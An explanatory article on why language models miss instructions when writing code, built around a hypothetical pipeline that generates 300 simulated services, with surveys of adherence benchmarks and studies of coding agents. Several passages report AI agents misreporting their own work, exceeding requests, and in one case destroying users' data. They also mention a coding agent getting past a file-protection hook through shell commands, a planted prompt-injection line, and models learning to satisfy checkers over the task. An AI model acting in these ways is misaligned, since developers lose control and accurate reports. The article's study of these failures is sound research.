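# Reliability of code written by language models: why instructions are missed and how pipelines depend less on compliance

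## What does it mean for a program to rely on a model's compliance?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, including source code, and it can then write a program from a description. Companies use models this way on a large scale. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha et al., 2026) cites Google as reporting that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in 2026, up from more than 25% in late 2024.

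A programmer who asks a model for code usually reads it before using it. A *pipeline* is a program that builds a prompt (the text that goes to the model), calls the model, and then stores, runs or ships the returned code without a person reading every line. Its developers write what the pipeline needs from the code into the prompt as *instructions*. The pipeline relies on the model's compliance wherever it continues as though the model had followed an instruction, without checking whether it did.

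### A pipeline that writes 300 services

Imagine a pipeline that generates 300 simulated services: a bank, a shop, a calendar and so on, each of them one Python class. Its developers want practice grounds for AI agents, since no real bank will let a half-trained agent make ten thousand withdrawals. Every prompt carries the same eight rules:

1. The file defines a class `Service` with the methods `reset(seed)` and `call(name, args)`.
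2. The service logs every call before acting on it.
3. Random numbers come only from the generator that the pipeline supplies.
4. The service returns errors in a fixed form and never raises them.
5. The code does not touch the network or the file system.
6. `snapshot()` returns the whole state as JSON, a standard text format for data.
7. No account falls below zero.
8. The file of shared data types stays unchanged.

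Real pipelines look much like this. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generated 191 such services as Python classes. Its prompt has a rule similar to rule 4, telling the model to return a small dictionary with the reason for a failure instead of raising an exception. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes the same approach for personal applications. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 services, averaging just under 2,000 lines of code each. Nobody reads the code because 300 services of that length come to about 600,000 lines.

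The pipeline first fills in a template with the description of one service, the eight rules and the shared types, then sends the result to a model. According to *Create a Message*, a reference page for Anthropic's Claude models, the program sends a list of messages and receives the next message in the conversation, up to a maximum length that the program chooses.

A pipeline has to extract the code from the model's message, which may also contain a paragraph of explanation before the code and a remark about edge cases after it. This step can break easily. In its *Migration guide*, Anthropic warns developers moving to Claude Opus 5 that a reply may now open with blocks of the model's reasoning. A program that treats the first block as the answer stops working, so it should select blocks by type.

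The pipeline then saves the code as, say, `bank.py`, which another program later imports and calls. The pipeline usually checks the code along the way. Song and colleagues parse each assembled class file and discard those with invalid syntax. Wang and colleagues run each new component in isolation, and if it crashes they send the error message and the faulty code back to the model, up to five times. Checks like these catch code that has invalid syntax or crashes, but they miss code that runs without errors and does the wrong thing, such as a bank that writes its log a moment too late.

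### Why an instruction is not a guarantee

A model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* that at each step the model produces a probability distribution over the next token, given all the text before it, and the software draws from that distribution. The eight rules are part of that text, so they shift the probabilities. Rule 2 makes code that logs first more likely, but the model can still produce code that logs second. According to Scotti and colleagues, the usual remedies, such as putting worked examples in the prompt or asking the model to reason step by step, also make errors rarer but do not rule them out.

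*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent that directs its own work with an ordinary loop. A `for` loop over eight web pages visits all eight because the programming language's runtime makes it do so. A model in charge of the same job can skip the fifth page or fetch the first one twice. Although the paper is about such agents, its argument also applies to any rule that a model receives only as text.

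Small error rates also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a model follows each rule with probability 0.99 and that misses are independent. A given service then follows all eight rules with probability 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, so around 23 of the 300 services break at least one rule. At 0.9999 per rule, there is still roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one service in the batch breaks a rule. Misses are surely not independent here, since the 300 prompts share their wording and misses probably cluster, but clustering changes the odds without reducing them to zero.

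Hosted models can produce different outputs from the same prompt even at a *temperature* of 0. Temperature controls how evenly the random draw spreads over the candidates. In the textbook account, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives, a model at temperature 0 always takes the most probable token and so produces the same output every time. But Anthropic notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, and its interface now rejects any non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and later. In the experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 produced between 6 and 11 different versions of the code per experiment, all of them correct and differing only in things like variable names and comments. According to *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), developers who need exact repetition can run an open model on their own machines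 under controlled conditions, or store replies and reuse them.

But a deterministic model can still break a rule. If the most probable bank code logs too late, the model will return code that logs too late every time. That consistency helps with debugging, but something outside the model has to enforce the rule for it to hold whatever the model writes.

### Passing the tests and breaking the rules

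Here is a bank that a model might plausibly return:

```python
import json

class Service:
    def __init__(self, rng, log):
        self.rng, self.log = rng, log

    def reset(self, seed):
        self.rng.seed(seed)
        self.accounts = {"ana": 100, "ben": 40}

    def call(self, name, args):
        result = getattr(self, "do_" + name)(**args)
        self.log.append((name, args))
        return result

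    def do_withdraw(self, account, amount):
        if not 0 < amount <= self.accounts[account]:
            raise ValueError("invalid amount")
        self.accounts[account] -= amount
        return {"ok": True}

    def snapshot(self):
        return json.dumps(self.accounts)
```

A tester thinking about banking would withdraw 30 from Ana's 100 and check that the balance is 70, then try to withdraw 500 and check that the balance has not changed. The class passes both tests, as long as the second one catches the exception.

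It also breaks two rules. The method `call` performs the operation before writing to the log, which violates rule 2, and `do_withdraw` raises a `ValueError` where rule 4 requires an error in the fixed form, perhaps `{"ok": False, "error": "invalid amount"}`. Because the exception leaves `call` before the logging line runs, a refused withdrawal is never logged. A program that drives all 300 services and relies on each call returning a dictionary will crash at the first overdraft. A withdrawal from an unknown account also breaks rule 4, because the dictionary lookup raises a `KeyError` before Python reaches the `raise` statement on the next line.

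*Functional correctness* means that code passes tests of its behaviour. *Adherence* is the share of instructions the code follows, and *strict adherence* requires the code to follow all of them. This bank is functionally correct on its two tests, but its adherence is six out of eight, so it fails strict adherence.

For this reason, researchers measure correctness and instruction following separately. *SWE-IF* (2025) adds 30 code instructions to existing coding tests, each with a small program that verifies it. Across 31 models, a score that combined correctness with instruction following matched human preference best. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) uses the original tests to measure correctness and a language model to judge adherence, which is told to ignore whether the code works. *CIFE* (2025) uses separate prompts to judge adherence and correctness. *DevIntent* (2026) also counts violations of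 requirements that developers intended but never stated, in code that passes valid tests.

How often models miss stated instructions is an empirical question, and good test results do not settle it. Results on short problems are now very good. Rua and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7% of a set of LeetCode programming exercises. Even on these exercises, correct programs differed in ways that the correctness score does not measure. The slowest model's correct solutions took on average 1.6 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's.

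### Three levels of assurance

Anthropic's interface has two settings for how much a model writes, and only one of them is enforced from outside the model. With `task_budget`, the model receives a token allowance and a running countdown, which Anthropic describes as a suggestion. The model does not receive `max_tokens`; generation ends when the output reaches that ceiling. This guarantees only that the reply won't exceed the ceiling, and a reply that hits it may well stop in the middle of a function.

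*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 open-source agentic systems and sorts requirements into three levels by how strongly the program enforces them. Rule 5, the ban on network and file access, can be at any of the three.

At the weakest level, the requirement is *prompt-only*, meaning that developers state it to the model and nothing checks that the code meets it. The requirement fails whenever the model makes a mistake, and it can also fail because of other text in the prompt. If the description of the shop came from a web page where somebody had planted a line asking for live exchange rates, the model might write code that downloads them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

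A *code-checked* requirement is one that the pipeline tests, rejecting or repairing any output that breaks it. For rule 5, the pipeline could scan each file and reject those that import a networking library. It would then depend on the check being correct rather than on the model following the rule. This scan would miss code that reads files with Python's built-in `open`, which needs no import.

A check can also miss changes because of where it runs. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands in a project over many steps. Developers can attach scripts that run at fixed points in its work. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* includes a script that blocks edits to protected files, which is what rule 8 needs. However, the script runs before the agent's editing tools, and Anthropic notes that Claude can also change files through shell commands. To catch every change,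 a developer also has to check the files themselves.

The strongest level is *capability-bound*, where the code cannot break the requirement because it lacks the means to do so. Developers can run the bank in a container with no network connection and no access to important files outside it. The generated class can then import any library, but its attempts to connect will fail. Weng and colleagues write that a requirement of this kind does not fail. That is true as long as people keep the capability absent. If a colleague connects the container to the network for an afternoon of debugging, rule 5 again depends on the model following the prompt.

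Real pipelines do not always fit into one level. Song and colleagues back up their instruction not to raise exceptions with 100 rounds of trial calls, which a second model judges. They keep any service that passes at least 85% of them, so a service that occasionally raises an exception can get through.

### The model call as a contract

A requirement also applies at a particular moment. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Weng et al., 2026) uses an older theory of programs to specify when. In 1969, Tony Hoare proposed specifying a piece of code by a triple, {P} C {Q}. If the pre-condition P holds when the code C starts, the post-condition Q holds when it ends. Bertrand Meyer later brought the idea into everyday software development as "contracts". The paper's example is a function that finds the largest number in a list. P requires that the list is not empty, and Q requires that the result is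 in the list and that no element exceeds it.

For a model call, C becomes M(π(x)). Here x is the data that the program holds, π is the template that turns the data into a prompt, and M is the model. The contract K then has three parts:

K = K_pre ∪ K_prompt ∪ K_post

K_pre holds the conditions that must be met before the pipeline calls the model. The bank's pipeline might confirm that it has a description of the service and an intact copy of the types file. K_prompt holds everything that shapes the request, such as the eight rules and the length limit. K_post holds the conditions a reply must meet for the pipeline to accept it, before anything uses it.

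The function that finds the largest number has a readable body, so a developer can prove once that Q follows from P, and every caller can rely on that proof until the body changes. A model call has no such body to reason about. Weng and colleagues conclude that its post-condition never holds by construction, so it holds only where the program checks it.

The part of the contract a rule belongs to does not determine its level of assurance. A length limit and rule 2 both belong to K_prompt, but the length limit is binding, while rule 2 is only a request if nothing else enforces it. To make rule 2 hold, the developers have to restate it in K_post as something the pipeline can test, or move the logging out of the model's code.

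Generated code adds a further complication because the reply is itself a program. The pipeline can check some rules once, when the file arrives, such as whether it defines a class `Service` with the right methods. But Rule 7 applies to every call that anyone will ever make to the bank, and trial withdrawals can't cover them all. Without a proof that the code follows Rule 7, the pipeline has to check the balances each time the service runs.

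## How often do models miss instructions in controlled coding tests?

Researchers measure adherence with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every model receives in the same wording. In an adherence benchmark, each programming task comes with a list of instructions about the code, which researchers usually call constraints. The model writes a program, and the researchers check which constraints the program meets.

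### From constraints to scores

Each constraint must be judged as met or not met, so it should contain only one requirement. Researchers call such constraints atomic. Rule 4 of the simulated services is not atomic, because it requires the service to return errors in a fixed form and never to raise them. The bank in the previous section broke both requirements. It met six of eight rules, or 75%, but if the developers split rule 4 in two, it would meet six of nine, or 67%.

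A parser, a program that analyses the structure of code, can check some constraints. For others, such as "the code is readable", researchers usually ask a second language model, called a judge model, to read the task, the constraints and the code and answer yes or no for each constraint. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduces the MultiCodeIF benchmark, which uses parsers for most constraints on data types and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge for code quality.

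Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CodeIF*, give formulas for the two usual scores. Take m tasks, where task i has nᵢ constraints, and let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the program for task i meets constraint j and 0 if it does not. The completely satisfied rate (CSR) and the soft satisfied rate (SSR) are then:

CSR = (1/m) · Σᵢ Πⱼ rᵢⱼ

SSR = (1/m) · Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) · Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

The first formula multiplies its factors, so a single missed constraint reduces a task's contribution to zero. The second averages the share of constraints met. Suppose two services follow all eight rules and the third, the bank, follows six. The strict score is 2/3, or 67%, while the partial score is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 92%.

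### Four benchmarks from 2025

Yan and colleagues gave 35 models 1,200 tasks in Java, Python, Go and C++, with an average of 12.9 constraints per task, such as how to name variables or which control structures to avoid. GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share of programs that met every constraint, 44.4%, and DeepSeek-V3 met the highest average share of constraints per program, 82.1%. Claude's average was only 72.7%, below that of several models that met every constraint less often, so its misses must have been concentrated in fewer programs. A pipeline that discards every program with a miss would have done slightly better with Claude, but a programmer who fixes each miss by hand would have had less work with DeepSeek-V3.

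*CIFE* contains 1,000 Python tasks with about seven constraints each, in 13 categories such as error handling, security and documentation. In one example, a model asked to write a web service that registers users produces code that runs but stores passwords in plain text, although the instructions require hashing them. The paper's abstract reports that strong models reach over 90% partial adherence but only 39 to 66% strict adherence. In the detailed results for the 14 models, which differ slightly from that summary, six models exceed 90% on the partial score, and five of those have strict scores between 59% and 66%. The sixth, OpenAI's o3-mini, works through a problem in writing before it answers and has a strict score of 84%. The 39% strict score is from a small IBM model with a partial score of 82%. Counting only programs that the judge also found completely correct lowers o3-mini's strict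 score from 84% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 66% to 48%.

MultiCodeIF gives the best evidence on which constraints models miss. Of its 2,021 tasks in 14 languages, 1,526 have a single constraint, so the number of rules does not affect the comparison on those tasks. Two of the six models it tests are small, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and they lower some of the averages. The last column therefore gives the range for the four large models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

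| Kind of constraint | Example | Average of six models | Four large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | use a given library | 73.6% | 75–79% |
| Code context | use a method from existing code | 71.3% | 75–82% |
| Exemplar | imitate an example | 58.8% | 69–75% |
| Algorithm | run in constant time | 54.7% | 62–70% |
| Scenario | suit a programming contest | 52.3% | 48–77% |
| Coding style | follow a naming convention | 51.8% | 53–61% |
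| Data structure | use a binary search tree | 49.3% | 50–55% |
| Interface specification | return a list | 46.8% | 50–52% |
| Code quality | be readable | 33.0% | 27–67% |

Code quality has the lowest average mainly because the small models scored 5% and 2% on it. Every model did poorly on interface specifications, and the large ones each met about half of them. This matters in a pipeline because a service whose `call` method has the wrong parameters or return type is incompatible with the program that calls it.

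The true rate may be higher. *CIFE* found input and output handling to be among the easier categories, and security and optimisation the hardest. The two benchmarks differ in how they define categories and in how they check code. MultiCodeIF mostly checks interfaces with parsers, which may reject working code if they are too strict, while CIFE uses a judge model, which may accept broken code if it is too lenient.

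*CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids judges by attaching tests to every instruction. It adds 879 instructions, modelled on programmers' code review comments, to 122 Python tasks. A typical instruction asks for a particular error message when the input is invalid. Nine models received these instructions either together with the task or one at a time over a conversation.

With one added instruction, GPT-4-Turbo passed all the tests on 51.4% of the simpler tasks, slightly below the 54.3% it solved without one. When instructions were added over several rounds and the code had to satisfy every instruction so far, its score fell to 30.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 50.9% to 26.4%. The number of instructions grew with the number of rounds, so the drop could come from the longer conversation, the longer list of instructions, or both. A single instruction had a much larger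 effect when the task depended on other code in the same project file, lowering Claude's score from 56.6% to 26.3%.

### Newer models

The models in these four benchmarks date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Three tests from the second half of 2026 cover later models.

In *MTAC-IFBench*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as coding agents on 100 software projects, each with about seven turns of conversation and 13 constraints per turn. The best model, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of the constraints (the paper's "CSR") but met all of them in only 12.7% of turns. GLM-5.2 is made by Zhipu AI, where several of the researchers work. Claude Opus 4.6 met 78.6% of the constraints, and all of them in 8.7% of turns. GLM-5.2 met every constraint 27.6% of the time in the first two turns, but only 2.6% of the time in the ninth and tenth. The agents almost always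 put files in the right place and used the right character encoding, but struggled with exact quantities, such as a set number of lines, and with keeping names consistent across a project.

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested 12 models on 60 coding jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of the rules that applied and GPT-5.5 followed 83.1%. Some of this compliance is coincidental, because a model may do what a rule requires without having read it. The researchers therefore ran tasks with rules left out to see what models do by default. On rules that go against the defaults, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.6% and GPT-5.5 77.0%. All 12 models did worse on such rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

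Rule 5 for the simulated services probably matches what models do by default, since a simulated bank has little reason to open a network connection. Rule 4 conflicts with the usual Python practice of raising exceptions, so developers can expect more misses on it than an overall adherence score suggests.

A third test concerns prose, but programs check every constraint. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models for short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, such as an exact number of sentences or a ban on one letter. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 79.8% partial and 64.2% strict adherence across all list lengths. Its strict score fell below 50% at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Many of these constraints are harder than any of the eight rules, so the figures are better evidence of the effect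 of adding constraints than of the miss rate to expect in code.

None of these three tests includes GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved nearly all the LeetCode exercises in the previous section, and newer models may well miss fewer instructions. But the problem persisted as of October 2026. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models still struggled with the harder parts of a test that asks for structured documents.

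### What a miss rate means for 300 services

In the previous section, a model that followed each rule 99% of the time, with independent misses, produced about 23 faulty services out of 300. The results below use the same formula, p⁸ for a probability p of following each rule, for a range of rates.

| Probability per rule | Services that follow all eight rules | Expected number, out of 300, that break a rule |
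|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 171 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 101 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 23 |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 2 |

To bring the expected number of faulty services down to one, the model would have to follow each rule about 99.96% of the time.

The estimate of 101 faulty services assumes that misses are independent. At 0.95 compliance per rule, the batch of 300 services contains about 15 misses of each rule, or 120 in all. The number of faulty services could therefore be anywhere from about 15, if all the misses fall on the same services, to about 120, if no service has more than one. The estimate of 101 is near the top of that range.

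### Do misses occur independently?

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models miss instructions, using two benchmarks that keep the task the same while increasing the number of instructions. ManyIFEval asks for prose under one to ten instructions, and StyleMBPP asks for short Python programs under one to six style rules. Both benchmarks use code to check whether the model followed each instruction.

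The researchers tried to predict how often a model follows a whole list by multiplying its success rates on the separate instructions. When they measured those rates with each instruction alone in the prompt, the predictions for ten instructions in ManyIFEval were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they measured each rate with all ten instructions present, the error shrank to 2 points. For six rules in StyleMBPP, the errors were 31 points and 1 point. Multiplication therefore works well, provided that the rates come from prompts with the full list. A developer who tests rule 2 by itself, finds that the model follows it 99% of the time and puts 0.99 into the formula will be too optimistic. (A later section deals with why a longer list lowers the rates.)

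The formula p⁸ also assumes that every rule has the same rate in every service. Benchmarks usually publish only an average rate, and raising it to a power can give a very inaccurate result. For one model per benchmark, the table raises the average rate to the power of the average number of constraints and compares the result with the strict score the researchers observed.

| Source | Model | Constraints | Partial score | Predicted strict score | Observed strict score |
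|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues, ManyIFEval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 94% | 61% | 62% |
| *CIFE* | GPT-4o | 7 | 92% | 58% | 66% |
| Wen and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 13 | 80% | 6% | 13% |
| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 12.9 | 82% | 8% | 41% |
| Harada and colleagues, StyleMBPP | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 80% | 26% | 1% |

An observed score above the prediction means misses cluster. One reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. If the model followed every rule in half of the 300 services and followed each rule 90% of the time in the other half, the average rate per rule would still be 95%, but about 85 services would be faulty instead of 101.

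The last row shows the opposite result because of a single rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines to 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in only 2% when it had five others to follow. Nearly every program therefore broke at least one rule, although average compliance across the six rules was still 80%. The paper does not explain the drop, but the two rules may have conflicted if the model included the MIT licence notice that another rule requires. The standard text of that licence has a line of 78 characters, and adding a comment sign and a space makes it 80, one over the limit.

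Vasileva measured the correlation between failing one constraint and failing another, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067. The few strong correlations, up to about 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that involves the sentence count. The bank's refused withdrawal was similar, since a single exception broke both rule 4 and rule 2.

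For the simulated services, the most useful number is each rule's success rate when all eight rules are in the prompt. Harada and colleagues found that about 300 programs were enough for a stable estimate on StyleMBPP, so one batch of services would probably be enough here.

### How far to trust the scores

Judge models make mistakes, and strict scores magnify them. Harada and colleagues checked replies with a program and also had GPT-4o judge them. With ten instructions, GPT-4o judged that 65.7% of the replies followed all of them, but the true figure was 21.3%. Many of those instructions involve counting letters or sentences, which language models do poorly, so a model judging code may be more accurate. The judge in *CIFE*, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human programmers on a sample about as well as they agreed with each other, although it had also helped write the constraints.

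Grading errors can also make a model look worse than it is. Wen and colleagues' automatic verdicts matched human ones about 92% of the time, both for judge models and for checking scripts. If each verdict on a flawless turn had an 8% chance of being wrong, all 13 verdicts would be right only 34% of the time. Some turns counted as failures may therefore be flawless. In Harness-IF, a judge model contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts.

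The constraints are often artificial. Language models wrote many of them, and researchers favour those that a program can check easily. Goldstein and colleagues point out that developers also train models on such constraints, which may teach a model to satisfy the checker at the expense of the task. Most benchmarks also apply each constraint to the whole reply, as *IFHierBench* (2026) observes, whereas constraints in real applications often concern one part of it. Rule 4, for example, covers only what happens when a call fails.

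Finally, some lists contain constraints that no program can satisfy together. GPT-4 prepared the constraint lists for CodeIF with instructions to modify or delete conflicting constraints but to delete as few as possible, so some conflicts may remain. Each one lowers every model's strict score. Vasileva deliberately included 444 impossible prompts, such as one that bans the letter "e" and demands the word "telephone". No model met all the constraints, but in conflicts of this type the models tended to include the word and ignore the ban. A similar conflict can occur in the pipeline if a shop's description asks for receipts saved as files, which rule 5 forbids. A better model would not fix this, because the developers have to decide which of the two requirements they want.

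## Do coding agents follow the rules of real projects?

Researchers wrote the constraints in those benchmarks, often with a language model's help. Programmers who work with coding agents write their own rules, usually in a *context file*, a text file with a name like `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that the agent loads at the start of every session. If the developers of the 300 services gave the job to a coding agent, they would put the eight rules in such a file.

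### What developers write in context files

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues of 2,300 context files. About 70% of those files contain details of how to write code for the project, 68% describe its architecture and 62% give the commands that build and run it. Only 14.5% cover security, and the same share covers performance. The median file that Voria and colleagues studied has 638 words, and the longest has more than 16,000.

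Much of this text reads more like documentation than orders. Voria and colleagues used a language model to extract every candidate instruction from 621 versions of context files, and found about 24 per version. Nearly a third were not explicit, so an agent would have to infer the rule from an example or the surrounding text. Others were explicit but specified nothing concrete.

Even a clear instruction can be hard to audit, because the finished files may not show whether the agent followed it. One example is "Run the linter", which tells an agent to run a program that checks coding style. Rule 2 of the simulated services is easier to audit, because anyone who opens `bank.py` can see whether the logging line comes before the withdrawal.

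### Rules that agents always follow and rules that they never follow

To find out whether agents carry out these instructions, Voria and colleagues linked the context files to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had already made in 268 public projects. For each commit, they knew which version of the file was in force at the time.

There were thousands of rules, too many to check by hand, so a small code model wrote a checking script for each one. For a rule that method names must be in camelCase, for example, the script reads the method names in the changed files and returns yes or no. The model wrote ten candidate scripts per rule and ten test pairs, each with one invented commit that obeys the rule and one that breaks it. The researchers kept a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and at least one other script agreed with it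 on 60% or more of those correctly judged pairs. They then ran it on every real commit that changed a relevant type of file.

Most of the instructions dropped out on the way:

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the model extracted | 14,902 |
| Explicit | 10,324 |
| Explicit, and ask for a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also leave a trace in the files | 6,552 |
| Have an accepted script | 4,123 |
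| Apply to at least one commit | 2,053 |

On average, agents followed these 2,053 instructions in 59.8% of the commits where they applied. But agents followed most instructions either in every such commit (1,116, or 54.4%) or in none (766, or 37.3%). They followed only 171 (8.3%) in some commits but not others.

Among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were either always or never followed. If every instruction had the same independent 59.8% chance of being followed in each commit, that share would be only about 9% over five commits. Whether an agent follows an instruction therefore seems to depend mostly on the instruction and the project, and much less on luck from one commit to the next.

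This changes what a miss rate means for the simulated services. If a model follows five of the eight rules in every service and the other three in none, its average compliance is 62.5% and all 300 services are faulty. If the average were the same but the slips were independent, about seven services would be clean. But the consistent faults are far easier to find. A developer who checks three services against all eight rules will discover all three neglected rules, whereas a rule that the model breaks 1% of the time has only about a 3% chance of being broken in at least one of the three. The check has to cover every rule because, as Voria and colleagues point out, a reviewer who samples a few rules may happen to pick ones that agents always follow.

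### How solid the split is

Most instructions applied to only a few commits. The median was three, and 540 instructions applied to exactly one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. This inflates the share of instructions that are always or never followed, but that share falls only from 91.7% to 86.2% when the researchers require five commits per instruction.

The scripts are a bigger worry. When one of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3%) did what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. For instance, a developer mentions one file name to illustrate a naming style, and the script accepts only that name, so it fails commits that obey the rule. Other scripts are too lenient. Of the 4,123 accepted scripts, 62.3% return "compliant" when a commit contains nothing relevant to check. The researchers filtered out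 commits with the wrong file types, but some irrelevant commits probably remained.

As a rough calculation, suppose 28.7% of the 2,053 scripts with results are faulty, as in the spot check. If all the faulty ones belong to the "never" group, removing them cuts that group from 37% of rules to 12%. If they all belong to the "always" group, removing them raises the "never" group to 52%. In both cases, at least 88% of the remaining rules are still at one extreme or the other. The finding that most rules fall at the extremes is therefore much more reliable than the estimated size of either group.

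Another flaw, whose effect is harder to bound, is that the scripts check whole files and cannot distinguish the agent's lines from existing ones. A violation that a human left in a file years ago counts against the agent each time it edits that file, which alone could put a rule in the "never" group. The researchers also did not observe the agents without the context file. Huang and colleagues, in the tests described above, found that models follow some rules by default, so the agents might have followed some of the "always" rules even without the instruction.

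Most differences in compliance between kinds of rules were too weak to rely on. However, agents followed instructions about implementation 63.6% of the time and those about testing 49.2%, and this gap persisted at every evidence threshold. Compliance with rules about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, averaged 34.0%, but that figure is based on only 50 instructions. Copilot's commits complied more often than Claude Code's, 66.0% against 52.2%. The comparison does not adjust for the mix of rules, so the difference may reflect what Copilot's users ask for.

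### What developers complain about

Scripts can only find missed instructions that show up in files, so Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for moments when a developer objected. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects whose developers had published their conversations with coding agents. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor, and others used one from the command line, where people tend to give agents larger tasks.

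GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass removed records that the conversation did not support, reducing 29,896 episodes to 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The same model sorted the episodes into seven forms. An episode can have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

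| Form | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the developer's constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreports its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Writes faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnoses the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Does more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
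| Issues malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Broken constraints are the most common problem, well ahead of faulty code. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent built a whole migration procedure. Others had to repeat themselves after asking agents to stop requesting confirmation, or to mark a task as done only after approval. In 73.7% of these episodes, GPT-5.4 found no better explanation than that the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received.

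The category is slightly wider than its definition, which covers explicit constraints. In the paper's example, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that destroyed the existing users' data, and its next change would have deleted the user database again. The developer seems not to have forbidden this beforehand, but according to the write-up, the agent should have inferred the constraint. On 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's choice of form matched the label two experts had agreed on 84% of the time.

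Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and about 90% led only to extra work and lost trust for the developer. But developers limited the harm by pushing back. In the 1,504 episodes where the conversation shows a resolution, the agent fixed the problem after pushback 91.5% of the time and noticed it by itself 3.0% of the time.

### Why a share of complaints is not a failure rate

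The 38.3% is the share of complaints that were about constraint violations, not the chance that an agent breaks a constraint. Nobody counted how many constraints the developers stated and the agents respected. If an agent broke one constraint in a thousand and made no other mistakes, constraint violations would still account for 100% of the complaints about it.

The same caution applies to the trend. From February 2025 to April 2026, Tang and colleagues found fewer episodes per developer message, while constraint violations made up a growing share of them, both in editors and on the command line. Constraint violations could still have become less frequent. For example, if developers complained 100 times per thousand messages at the start and 60 times at the end, and the share about constraints rose from 35% to 45%, complaints about constraints would have fallen from 35 to 27 per thousand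 messages. The trend does suggest that agents improved faster at other things, since the shares for faulty code and wrong diagnoses went down. Changes in the models and in who used them could both have contributed.

Complaints also miss every fault that a developer silently fixed, tolerated or never saw. Developers may fix a small bug without comment but are likely to complain when an agent ignores an instruction for the third time, so constraint violations may be overrepresented. But they don't complain about a broken rule that has no visible effect, as when the bank writes its log a moment too late. In a pipeline where nobody reads the code, there would be no complaints whatever the model did.

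### Long handbooks in simulated companies

With a benchmark, researchers can count both how often agents miss a rule and how often they had the chance to follow one. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. None of the tasks is about programming, but each pairs a short request with a standing document that determines how the agent may carry it out, much as a context file does. The median request has 53 words. The handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages, with a median of 37, which makes them far longer than most context files.

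Experts wrote ten base handbooks, and every task changes one of them, for example by altering who may approve a payment or how long a laboratory result stays valid, so a model that has seen one version cannot rely on it in another. The agent works in a simulated company with files, email, chat and a calendar, and takes about 30 actions per task. Programs then check the final state of each task against about 13 criteria, for a total of 824 across all tasks. About 28% of the criteria check that the agent did not take a particular action. In one task the agent has to add three exit interviews to a calendar that already holds 283 events, and one criterion requires exactly 286 at the end.

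A run passes only if it meets every criterion. In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of runs, and the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%. Scores have risen quickly since then. Surge AI, the company behind HANDBOOK.md, publishes current rankings for all its benchmarks on its *DAYJOB* page, which shows Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 52.3%. With 13 criteria per task, a model with that score would meet each criterion about 95% of the time if misses were independent.

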